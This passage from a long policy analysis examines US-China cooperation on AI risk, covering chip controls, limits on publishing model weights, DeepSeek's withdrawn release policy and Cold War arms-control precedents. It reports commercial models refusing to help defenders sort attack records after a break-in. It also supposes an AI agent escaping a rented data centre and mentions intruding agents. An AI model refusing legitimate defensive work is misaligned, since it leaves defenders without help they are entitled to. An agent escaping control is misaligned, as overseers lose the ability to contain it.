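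Sharing users' identities under that proposal would be difficult because the American and Chinese governments disagree about who is a terrorist, and an American company would be reluctant to send Beijing the details of a user who might be a dissident. Sharing patterns of misuse without identities would be safer and would still help the other country's companies recognise the same tricks.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes chip licences that record the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move, and officials would verify the disposal of worn-out chips to prevent secret resale. Chips that report their own location could make these records harder to fake, though they have their own problems. Against small groups, records of who rents computing power may matter more than records of who owns it.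 According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. A criminal group would find it easier to rent those for a week than to buy them.

Incident reports would take little effort to send, though writing them would be embarrassing. Chan's main argument for an emergency line is that an attacker in one country could make an attack seem to come from the other. A quick call might prevent retaliation against the wrong target. The two governments agreed in 2026 to set up a channel on AI, but it will only be useful if companies promptly tell their own governments about incidents. The Australian case, in which an allied government waited about three months, is not encouraging.

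Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection, wants cooperation to begin with specific dangers and grow by small steps. Qi also warns against broad limits on the spread of AI, which could hold back poorer countries. Most of the measures above would meet these conditions. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, worries more about checking compliance. Computers and biological laboratories have no large, distinctive sites for inspectors to find, and governments have never agreed on a verification system for the treaty banning biological weapons. His objection applies better to a small group with a downloaded model than to the company that trained it, whose data centres are visible from space, so it is a reason to act before the model is downloaded.

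### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

The last part of a regime would be a limit on publishing the most dangerous model weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match an expert virologist. Nearly all of today's open models would still be allowed. The paper argues that releasing such weights to the public may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower such as China, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to make a biological weapon.

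Even so, China would lose more from this part of the regime than from any other, because its AI industry depends so heavily on open models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) gives several reasons why Chinese companies release their models' weights. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 showed start-ups that an open release attracts investors and talented staff. Companies short of chips also struggle to serve millions of users while training their next model, and users who download the weights supply their own computing power. Alibaba may hope that people who build on its Qwen models will buy its cloud services too. Even Baidu, which had kept its models closed, now releases the weights of some of its best ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

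The Chinese government also benefits from China's open models, which put Chinese technology into workplaces around the world and undercut the prices of American companies that keep even their older models closed. Webster suggests this may appeal to leaders who resent the chip controls.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict publication. The most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone using one to reach many Chinese citizens would have to get past identity checks and surveillance. Webster thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests could change Beijing's mind, but says it evidently had not by August 2026. A US–UK government analysis had found that the best recent Chinese models still lagged in hacking ability.

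Xi's public position leaves room for either choice. In a July 2026 speech, he called for the world to encourage open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable. That month, Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported that Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. By October there was a formal proposal for export controls. A Straits Times column, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), interpreted the proposal as a sign that Beijing could shut off the flow of models, though Beijing was not yet doing so.

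These plans seem to be motivated more by protecting Chinese technology than by worry about terrorists. That may not matter much for non-proliferation, because a model that Beijing keeps in China to protect a trade secret is just as unavailable to a gang in another country as one it keeps there for safety.

American policy on open models is also unsettled. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, and OpenAI and Meta have released some. Yet *Red Lines* (June 2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described advanced Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat to national security. It counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and listed their open weights and low prices among its concerns. Beijing would not accept a rule that treated Chinese open models as a danger and American ones as a contribution to science, so a workable limit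 would have to depend on what a model can do, regardless of where it was made.

Open weights also help defenders, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in. Staff at the American company needed AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruding American agents. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack material. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines, so no outside company saw the evidence. Commey, who describes the episode, points out that nobody has measured how often commercial models refuse such work or how much difference GLM-5.2 made.

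### What does withholding a model achieve?

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Chinese rules require companies that offer AI services to the public to handle incidents and, in some cases, to register their algorithms, but they give the government no way to recall copies held abroad. The decision to publish therefore has to be right the first time, and Commey offers a mathematical model for making that decision.

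In the model, a developer with a useful but dangerous AI system has four options. It can keep the system on its own servers, give it to selected defenders first and publish it later, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost no safeguards. Three groups respond. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or a rich criminal organisation, can steal a comparable system, distil one or find one abroad. Defenders include the many people who maintain software and protect networks. Opportunists are attackers with few resources who use whatever is freely available.

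If the developer withholds the system, adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random wait. Each group's chance of finding one stays constant over time, at a rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. At Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, withholding delays defenders longer, by an average of about 1.43 years compared with 1.05 for adversaries.

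The chance that a group still has no substitute for the system after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). Multiplying this by the system's usefulness to the group gives the capability that publication adds. If the system is equally useful to everyone, publication adds 0.39 units for the adversaries and 0.50 for the defenders after one year. Opportunists have almost no other way to get such a system, so their λ is near zero and they gain nearly the full unit. This supports the distinction between states and terrorists in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because withholding a model limits a small group with no alternative far more than a capable government that will soon have another.

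Commey then adds up the benefits and harms of each option over time, giving less weight to later years and applying an extra penalty to open releases because they are irreversible. With the illustrative numbers, the best option is to give selected defenders the system for about 1.7 years and then publish it. Publishing immediately with safeguards is a close second. Keeping the system closed permanently is clearly worse, and publishing it with hardly any safeguards is worst.

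Other numbers give other winners. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and these were the shares in which each option came out best:

| Option | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Publish with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep closed | 18.3% |
| Publish with hardly any safeguards | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument instead of estimating them from data, so these shares are not probabilities. Keeping the system closed is best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The direction of the effects is more informative. Keeping the system closed is best 2.5% of the time in the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse, and 38.2% of the time in the quarter with the most. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen belongs at the high end, but most open models probably don't.

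In the model, a head start for defenders works if they finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. If repairs take about five months on average and adversaries need about 1.05 years to find one, a one-year head start works roughly 70% of the time. If repairs take two years and adversaries need three months, the same head start works 11% of the time, and a longer one would hardly help.

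Commey does not model an agreement between countries, but the equations can be used to estimate what one might add. The rate at which adversaries find substitutes is the sum of the rates for each route, including releases by foreign companies. Suppose that Chinese open models accounted for half of the adversaries' rate of 0.95. If China stopped publishing them, the average wait for a substitute would double to about 2.1 years. Withholding a model would then achieve more, and American developers would have a better reason to do it.

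The effect on opportunists could be larger still, and the model probably overstates how much a country acting alone can reduce their misuse. It assumes that keeping a system closed cuts opportunistic misuse to 4% of its level under unrestricted release, even if a company abroad publishes something just as good. But opportunists would download the foreign model. Commey advises developers to review their decisions whenever a new foreign release appears, which implies that the 4% might not last.

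In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. It also estimated that one long test run would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at advertised prices. The longer tests covered only a handful of simulated networks, so the figures are rough. But they suggest that an American company that withholds a hacking tool on its own can expect to delay free copies by about half a year.

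### DeepSeek's limits on publication

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a policy close to what a regime would require of it. The company would compare each new model with the best open-weight model and the best closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three levels. DeepSeek could publish a model after ordinary checks if it was weaker than the best open one. A model that equalled or beat the best open one would need further analysis, safeguards and approval. If a model matched the best closed systems in any area, DeepSeek could publish the weights only with documented evidence that the remaining risk was well below its "red lines".

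DeepSeek would also test models without the filters that protect its website, because downloaded models don't include them. An internal ethics committee of at least seven people would approve the riskier releases.

The document was gone from DeepSeek's website the next day, the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). It is unclear whether DeepSeek changed its mind or posted the policy too early. Guancha also reported that Alibaba and Tencent had recently promised to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models. So some of China's largest developers were considering limits without any agreement with Washington.

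DeepSeek's lowest level requires only ordinary checks, and whether a model qualifies depends on what other companies have already published. If Meta or Moonshot released a dangerous model, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one without the extra analysis. This is reasonable for a single company, because the second release adds little danger once the first is out. But if every company followed the same rule, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. An agreement could prevent this by setting a fixed limit on the most dangerous abilities, but only if both American and Chinese companies kept to it.

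### The costs to each country

| Measure | Cost to the United States | Cost to China | Does it need the other country's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Expense, slower research, and the risk that strict vetting drives away foreign researchers | Expense and slower research at companies with closed models; little use for models they publish | No, although a theft in either country could endanger both |
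| Testing before release | Delays, and government testers with access to classified knowledge | Delays for companies that compete through frequent releases | Partly: each can test alone, but people can turn to the less careful country's models |
| Checking customers | Less privacy for users and fewer anonymous customers | The same, plus the risk that foreign users distrust Chinese identity checks | Yes, because a rejected customer can try the other country's companies |
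| Accounting for chips | Paperwork for chip sellers and cloud companies | Little for a private register; a shared one would expose smuggled chips and their suppliers | Only for a shared register |
| Reporting incidents | Embarrassment, lawsuits, and a rival's knowledge of American weaknesses | Embarrassment, and a rival's knowledge of Chinese weaknesses | Yes, for incidents that cross borders or look like an attack by the other government |
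| Limits on publishing the most dangerous weights | Fewer open releases by American companies and fewer tools for independent defenders | The same, plus a weaker position for companies that rely on open models to win users, investors and staff | Yes: if one country publishes, the other's restraint buys only months |

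## Why would controls aimed at China undermine a shared regime?

Customer checks, incident reports and limits on publishing weights all depend on China's help, and Beijing has to decide whether to give it while Washington restricts China's supply of chips. Critics of the controls argue that they make China less willing to join a shared regime, and less useful as a partner if it does. They describe several ways this could happen, some with much better evidence than others.

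### Safety as a cover for containment

Chinese officials may suspect that American safety proposals are another way to hold China back. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on technology policy, describes how that suspicion could have arisen in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. By his account, researchers first proposed governing AI through compute because they worried about misuse by anybody. In 2021 and 2022, the concern narrowed to China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse advanced AI or be first to build a system that matched humans at most tasks. This concern merged with an idea already popular in Washington, that the United States could slow a rival by controlling "choke points", the goods that only a few friendly countries make. Former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, took both ideas into the Biden administration,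 and the controls of October 2022 followed.

A Chinese official who knows this history has some reason to be wary, because an argument about misuse in general led to restrictions on China. Some Americans still argue for both safety and restrictions. Triolo quotes a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that democracies block their adversaries' access to chips, "isolating our worst adversaries" until they accepted the coalition's terms. In May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published a report on loopholes in the chip controls.

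Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the Anthropic report as a call to slow China's AI development. It also cites a remark by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". The Chinese researchers took the remark as a sign that Washington wanted to compete over norms as well as technology. They are research assistants at the university's AI governance centre, so their reading is not official policy.

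Official statements are similar in tone. On 16 November 2026 a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not divide it by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles, according to 第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). The next day her colleague Guo Jiakun accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries", Xinhua reported in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

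But Mao was objecting to exclusion and Guo to a chip rule. Neither dismissed AI safety as an American trick. In September Guo had said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI, although it wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to govern AI well together (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). The chip controls were four years old by then, so suspicion has not stopped Beijing from talking, though it gives up very little by doing so.

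China's worries about AI also appear in documents written for its own officials and companies. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, analyzed 44 government and company documents from the two countries line by line. They excluded international declarations to focus on what each country said at home. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and agreeing that a risk exists is much easier than accepting a rule about it. Still, Beijing would probably want some kind of AI safety policy even if Washington had never mentioned the subject.

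Triolo goes further and concludes that American policy has blocked an international safety regime and will keep blocking it. That was too strong, since the two governments agreed to start an AI dialogue about a year after he wrote. He also wants the whole industry to move to open-weight models, which would rule out a limit on publishing dangerous ones, so he and supporters of such a limit would disagree even without the controls. His most practical point is that Washington has blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which makes it harder for their researchers to attend the international meetings where experts could work out shared tests.

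### Asking for chips in return

China might also come to safety talks mainly to get the controls lifted. Chris McGuire, who ran US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Chinese diplomats complained about chips at the only earlier round, in Geneva in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the same account of what the Chinese delegation wanted, and the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) thinks this is unlikely to have changed much.

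Chinese sources partly confirm this. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI dialogue. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry said the United States had departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

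A government can reasonably ask for something in return for a safety measure, but hoping to trade the measure gives it a reason not to adopt it unilaterally. Although limits on publishing dangerous models would protect Chinese hospitals and banks too, Beijing might withhold them for as long as it thought it could trade them for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. American officials who expected this would then discount even sincere Chinese offers.

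One reply is to take chips off the agenda, so that nobody gains by waiting. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices without negotiation. The Carnegie Endowment would likewise reject any deal that offered chips for safety. But MacCarthy and Schonander would also exclude open-source policy from the talks, which would leave out the limit on publishing weights, where China's help matters most. Avoiding every subject on which the two governments might bargain will make the talks calmer but less productive.

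Beijing may also want the chips less than American officials assume. In May 2026 Reuters reported that Washington had approved H200 purchases by about ten Chinese companies, each of which could buy up to 75,000 chips, for a total of some 750,000. Nvidia had not delivered any when the Fudan researchers wrote later that month. Trump said the Chinese had chosen not to buy because they wanted to develop their own. The Fudan researchers reply that he was confusing cause and effect, since American conditions had held up the sales. But they also object to the conditions, because paying Washington a share of the revenue and accepting its tests would recognise its authority over the supply chain.

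Few H200s reached China after that. In the quarter that ended in July, licensed H200 shipments brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Companies such as Moonshot clearly want American chips, so much of the reluctance probably comes from the government. Beijing seems to want Washington to end the conditions, which is harder to offer in a safety deal than a few shipments of processors.

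### What a disclosure could give away

Safety rules depend on people admitting when something has gone wrong. Suppose Moonshot reported that one of its AI agents had escaped from a rented data centre in Malaysia. A useful report would include what the agent did, which machines it ran on and how it got out. BIS would learn from the same report which data centre to investigate. The report might also change the chip supplier's legal position, because the November rule depends on what exporters know about their customers.

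This argument rests more on incentives than on history. There is no well-known case of Washington using a safety disclosure to tighten a chip control, although the two governments have exchanged so little that one could hardly have arisen. The nearest documented worry is about the H200s, where the Fudan researchers write that the American testing requirement heightened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. If Chinese officials suspect that a chip test serves American intelligence, they will probably suspect the same of a form on which they have to report where their chips are.

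The United States has also done little to separate its AI dialogue with China from its export controls. Fudan University describes Treasury Secretary Bessent as the American representative in the planned dialogue, and his department helped direct and write the November rule. A Chinese official who gave the Treasury sensitive information about an AI incident would have to trust it not to use that information the next time it discussed export controls.

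China's decision can be written as a simple condition. Let *b* be the benefit to China of fewer attacks, *c* the cost of complying with the rules, *p* the chance that the United States uses China's disclosures against it, and *L* the loss if that happens. China joins if

*b* − *c* > *pL*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* = 10, *c* = 4 and *L* = 20. China gains 6 from joining before it counts the risk, and its expected loss is 20*p*, so it joins only if *p* is below 0.3. At *p* = 0.1 it gains 4 overall. At *p* = 0.4 it would lose 2, so it stays out, even though it would still like to see fewer attacks.

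*p* falls if the people who receive the reports cannot pass them to export control officials, or if the reports leave out hardware and locations. It rises with time, because the promise has to hold through changes of policy and of president. If the numbers above are totals over five years, and each year carries an independent 8% chance that Washington breaks its word, the chance over the whole period is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%, which is already too high. American chip policy has changed direction about once a year since 2022, so the yearly chance may be higher than 8%.

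*L* depends on how much China has to lose, and the November rule probably raised it. A Chinese company that admits to renting Blackwells abroad could now lose its compute, a greater risk than it faced before the rule. *L* would fall if China could replace American chips with its own. Halving *L* to 10 would raise the highest acceptable *p* from 0.3 to 0.6.

American investigators also have other sources, such as the filing that revealed ByteDance's chips in Norway. This lowers *L*, because *L* should include only losses caused by facts that Washington would not otherwise have discovered.

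China's decision also depends on whether it has to accept the whole package. Suppose that sharing reports of misuse accounts for 7 of the benefit, 3 of the cost and 4 of the possible loss, while a shared register of chips accounts for the remaining 3, 1 and 16. At *p* = 0.4, China rejects the package because the net benefit of 6 is less than the expected loss of 8. It would accept the misuse reports alone, because their net benefit of 4 exceeds an expected loss of 1.6. It would accept the register alone only if *p* fell below 0.125. The argument is therefore strong against a shared chip register but fairly weak against sharing misuse reports.

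### China's own chips

A Chinese company that cannot rely on Nvidia has a good reason to buy from Huawei. Gu (2024), in *A “Sputnik Moment” in China’s AI Sector*, warned that the controls could produce a self-sufficient Chinese AI industry, which would be harder for the two countries to manage together. Gu cited as a precedent a 2011 American law against cooperating with China in space, after which China built its own space station. A self-sufficient China would have less to fear from American threats to withhold chips, and no American register would include the chips it made.

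How far this has gone depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster. Measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, Huawei's output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of the estimate. McGuire puts the figure at about 2%, but he compares China's output with that of all American firms.

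Market shares give a very different impression. The Fudan researchers report that Chinese AI chips made up more than 41% of shipments in China in 2025. In October 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, according to 虎嗅网, though he relied on Huawei's own data and gave no percentage. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) described the same trend in June. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying his company had "dropped to zero" in China. Huawei is leading in a market that Nvidia can barely enter. Xu also said Huawei could not come close to meeting Chinese demand. Price quotes for one of its Ascend cards rose by 20 to 50% in two months.

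The production estimates are uncertain because a finished AI chip needs both a processor and fast memory, and China is short of the memory. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would soon have enough capacity to stop being the bottleneck for Ascend processors. Counting only processors would therefore suggest far more chips than Huawei can finish. The processors are also slow to make. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, takes three months for similar chips.

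Epoch AI calculates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips this year will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use a slower kind, and most of the rest depend on a foreign stockpile that should run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling could raise that share considerably, to about 11% in 2028 if Huawei got ten times as much smuggled memory as Chinese factories could supply, though Epoch AI considers that much implausible. These percentages are based on chip specifications, and Huawei's chips probably do less useful work than theirs suggest because its software is less mature. The estimates also leave out smaller Chinese chipmakers.

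American leverage depends mostly on how China's chip supply compares with America's, and by that measure the critics' argument is premature. China's main supplier makes a twenty-fifth of what Nvidia makes, so China still has a lot to gain from American chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

The critics have a stronger case on tracking, where the absolute number of chips matters. Huawei's output for 2026 would fill more than 1,100 data centres at the November rule's threshold for "significant" compute, all outside any American register. A criminal who wanted to run a downloaded model would need only a tiny fraction of one such data centre. Xu said that Huawei had no plans for a broad expansion abroad, so most of these chips should stay in China, where Beijing could track them if it chose to, though the United States would have to trust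 what Beijing reported.

It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. China's Made in China 2025 plan set ambitious targets for domestic chipmaking seven years before the first AI chip controls. But Nvidia warned investors in August 2026 that its exclusion was helping competitors win customers and developers. DeepSeek's experience fits that warning. According to Epoch AI, it once tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete the run. By October 2026, DeepSeek was publishing free software that lets programmers use the same code on Nvidia and Huawei chips.

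Relaxing the controls might not reverse any of this. The H200s that Chinese companies could have bought this year had nearly as much computing power as Huawei's entire output, but China took few of them. The Fudan researchers write that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on a foreign supply it regards as unstable. A new promise of steady supply would not be very convincing after four years of changing American rules.

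### Retaliation with rare earths

China has a choke point of its own because it refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, among other things. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it added five more, along with processing equipment and some battery materials. It also claimed authority for the first time over foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths, so a carmaker outside China could need Beijing's permission to ship its own product. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares this claim to the reach of American chip controls.

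After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China never suspended the April licences, which cover metals that go into missiles and electric cars.

The threat seems to have had an effect. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026) observed in May that Trump had held back new export controls during the truce. It expected each country to use the time to reduce its dependence on the other and prepare for the next round. A shared regime would be at risk if safety talks came to depend on a trade truce that both governments regard as temporary. If the truce collapsed over magnets, the presidents might stop meeting, and officials working on AI incidents could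 lose their political support.

China's response to the November rule, a major new chip control, is the best evidence against this fear. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November. A week later it extended a separate suspension, of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher who called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". Beijing may simply be waiting, since both suspensions run out in January, but so far it has only threatened to retaliate and has not withdrawn from the AI dialogue.

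China also kept one part of its metals policy in force throughout, a ban on dual-use exports to American military users. Washington says its own controls are likewise aimed at China's military. Because China has a similar ban, it is harder for Beijing to object in principle to controls on military buyers, although it can still object that the American controls also cover almost everyone else.

### Rivals who cooperate anyway

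More generally, export controls do not have to end talks on other matters, since rivals often work together against a common danger while denying each other technology. McGuire points out that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons, but in 1963 they set up a hotline and agreed to limit nuclear tests. Siddiqui and colleagues add that the two cooperated on nuclear safety to prevent accidental detonations.

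The Cold War is a better precedent for an emergency line or a shared warning about terrorists than for a joint register of data centres. The Soviet Union could build its own bombs and did not have to tell Washington where it bought the parts. Chinese developers, however, still depend on American chips, and some proposals for a regime would have China report on those chips.

Recent events can support either view. As the critics would expect, the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue in May 2026, during a truce in which Washington had held back new controls and approved H200 sales. But contrary to their view, Xi called for coordination on AI safety in November, three days after the Commerce Department issued the remote access rule. Neither case is strong evidence, because a president can call for coordination without doing anything that costs his country money.

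Actions that require a sacrifice would be better evidence, and the kind of action would help show which obstacle matters. If Beijing agreed to share patterns of misuse but refused to discuss where its chips were, the likely reason would be fear of disclosure. If it offered to do either in exchange for Blackwell chips, that would suggest it was bargaining. If it refused even a warning system that revealed nothing about hardware and cost almost nothing to run, suspicion of American motives would be the best explanation, and redesigning the reports would not help.

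The timing of changes in China's attendance at AI meetings will also help test the critics' argument. The two Chinese suspensions expire on 10 and 27 January 2027, and the November rule's grace period for existing data centres ends on 17 February. If China's technical experts stop attending as those deadlines pass and return when Washington relaxes a rule, the critics will have a strong case. If attendance instead rises and falls with the number of serious AI attacks on Chinese targets, regardless of changes to the chip rules, the controls are probably damaging cooperation less than the critics believe.

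## Could pressure make China more willing to agree?

Unlike the critics, Chris McGuire thinks export controls make China more willing to agree. He believes China will accept serious limits on AI only when it is so far behind that American models frighten it. He therefore wants Washington to close every loophole in the controls, in a campaign of "maximum pressure", while the two governments hold a narrow dialogue on safety that does not cover chips.

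He argues that China cares more about catching up with the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. While it thinks it can catch up, it will refuse any limit that would slow it down, or accept the limit and break it. If the gap were wide and growing, though, he thinks Beijing would want an agreement that put even modest limits on American AI, and would accept limits of its own in return. It would then keep the agreement, because the United States could use its better AI to catch China cheating and punish it.

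McGuire considers two alternatives and rejects both. Washington could loosen the controls and let China catch up, but it would then have to trust China to honour an agreement and not to use its new AI against Americans. Or it could leave things as they are until an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis changed Beijing's mind, which would mean relying on a disaster.

His list doesn't include a small, immediate agreement. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, proposed one in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). Beall would also tighten the controls, but he wanted Trump to leave Beijing in May with a joint sentence on shared AI risks and an official on each side to work on them. McGuire thought Trump should use the visit only to prepare for a later deal. Later events were closer to Beall's plan. Trump and Xi agreed in September on a system for alerting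 each other to serious AI incidents, and Washington tightened its chip rules in November.

### Does China put catching up first?

The 2024 talks in Geneva support McGuire's view. China's delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, although other agencies usually handle technical negotiations on AI. Beall's meetings in Beijing began similarly. The Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and strategists he met complained about export controls, then remote access, then blacklisted companies, always in that order. But they then asked to talk about managing risk.

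Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, warned a congressional commission against assuming that China shares the American fixation on having the most advanced models. Chinese companies already lead in open models, and China uses internet censorship to keep out the leading American AI services.

China's reluctance to buy H200s also suggests that a wider gap may frighten Beijing less than McGuire expects. A government that wanted above all to close the gap quickly would have bought the chips. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that Beijing would rather be behind for a while than depend on American chips permanently.

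### Which limits would China refuse?

McGuire is most convincing about limits that would slow China's research, such as a cap on the size of training runs, which a country that is behind has an obvious reason to reject. But telling Washington about a criminal group's tricks wouldn't slow anyone's research, and McGuire himself says that both countries want to stop non-state actors from building biological weapons with AI. In November Scott Bessent said he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China would give up little in that exchange, so its agreement wouldn't be much evidence that it would accept something painful, such as a limit on publishing model weights.

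He also says that leading Chinese military writers call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions to the Americans contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. When Beall mentioned that Washington and Moscow had spent over a decade building nuclear coordination, a Chinese counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

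This is good evidence that China will be a difficult partner, but it gives little reason to think that pressure will help. If Chinese strategists believe that a weaker power ruined itself by making concessions to a stronger one, they will be especially wary of conceding anything when China is weakest. Katz, an analyst quoted in The Star's *First Trump, then Putin go to China* (2026), said that China had long rejected caps on its nuclear arsenal until it approached rough parity with the United States and Russia. If Beijing applied that reasoning to AI, a wider American lead would postpone an agreement.

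China is not the only reluctant power. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. Thomas Countryman of the Arms Control Association, quoted in The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026), said that none of the three countries was taking active steps towards meaningful negotiations.

### What the Cold War treaties followed

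McGuire writes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within about nine months, the two governments had agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The timing is right, but "nothing" is too strong. Both countries had already signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions there, and both had paused their nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961. The crisis helped complete a test ban that negotiators had been working on since 1958.

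The Cuban missile crisis also supports the option McGuire rejects, which is a bigger problem for his argument. The United States had been far ahead in nuclear weapons for years before 1962 without getting a test ban. The crisis that October made the leaders more frightened but left the American lead much the same.

| Negotiation | Balance at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Only the United States had the bomb | The Soviet Union rejected international control of nuclear energy on American terms |
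| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | The United States had several times as many warheads | Emergency communications and a ban on most kinds of test |
| SALT I and the missile defence treaty, 1972 | Rough parity | The first limits on long-range missiles and on defences against them |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Rough parity overall, with new American missiles in Europe | Both countries destroyed a whole class of missile |
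| START I, 1991 | Rough parity in weapons, while the Soviet economy was failing | Deep cuts in long-range weapons |

The American lead in nuclear weapons was widest in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have given up its bombs only after international controls were working, and the Soviet Union chose to build its own. Agreements limiting the size of the arsenals came only after the two sides were roughly equal. The modest agreements of 1963 came while the United States was well ahead, which gives McGuire's view some support if he wants a modest agreement.

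McGuire doesn't use the best precedent for his argument, which is NATO's 1979 decision to put new American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate about them. Soviet delegates walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived in 1983, but they came back in 1985. Under the 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. Pressure seems to have worked in that case. But the Americans had offered to remove the missiles that were causing the pressure, whereas McGuire would keep the chip controls out of the talks.

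### Would a stronger America keep its promises?

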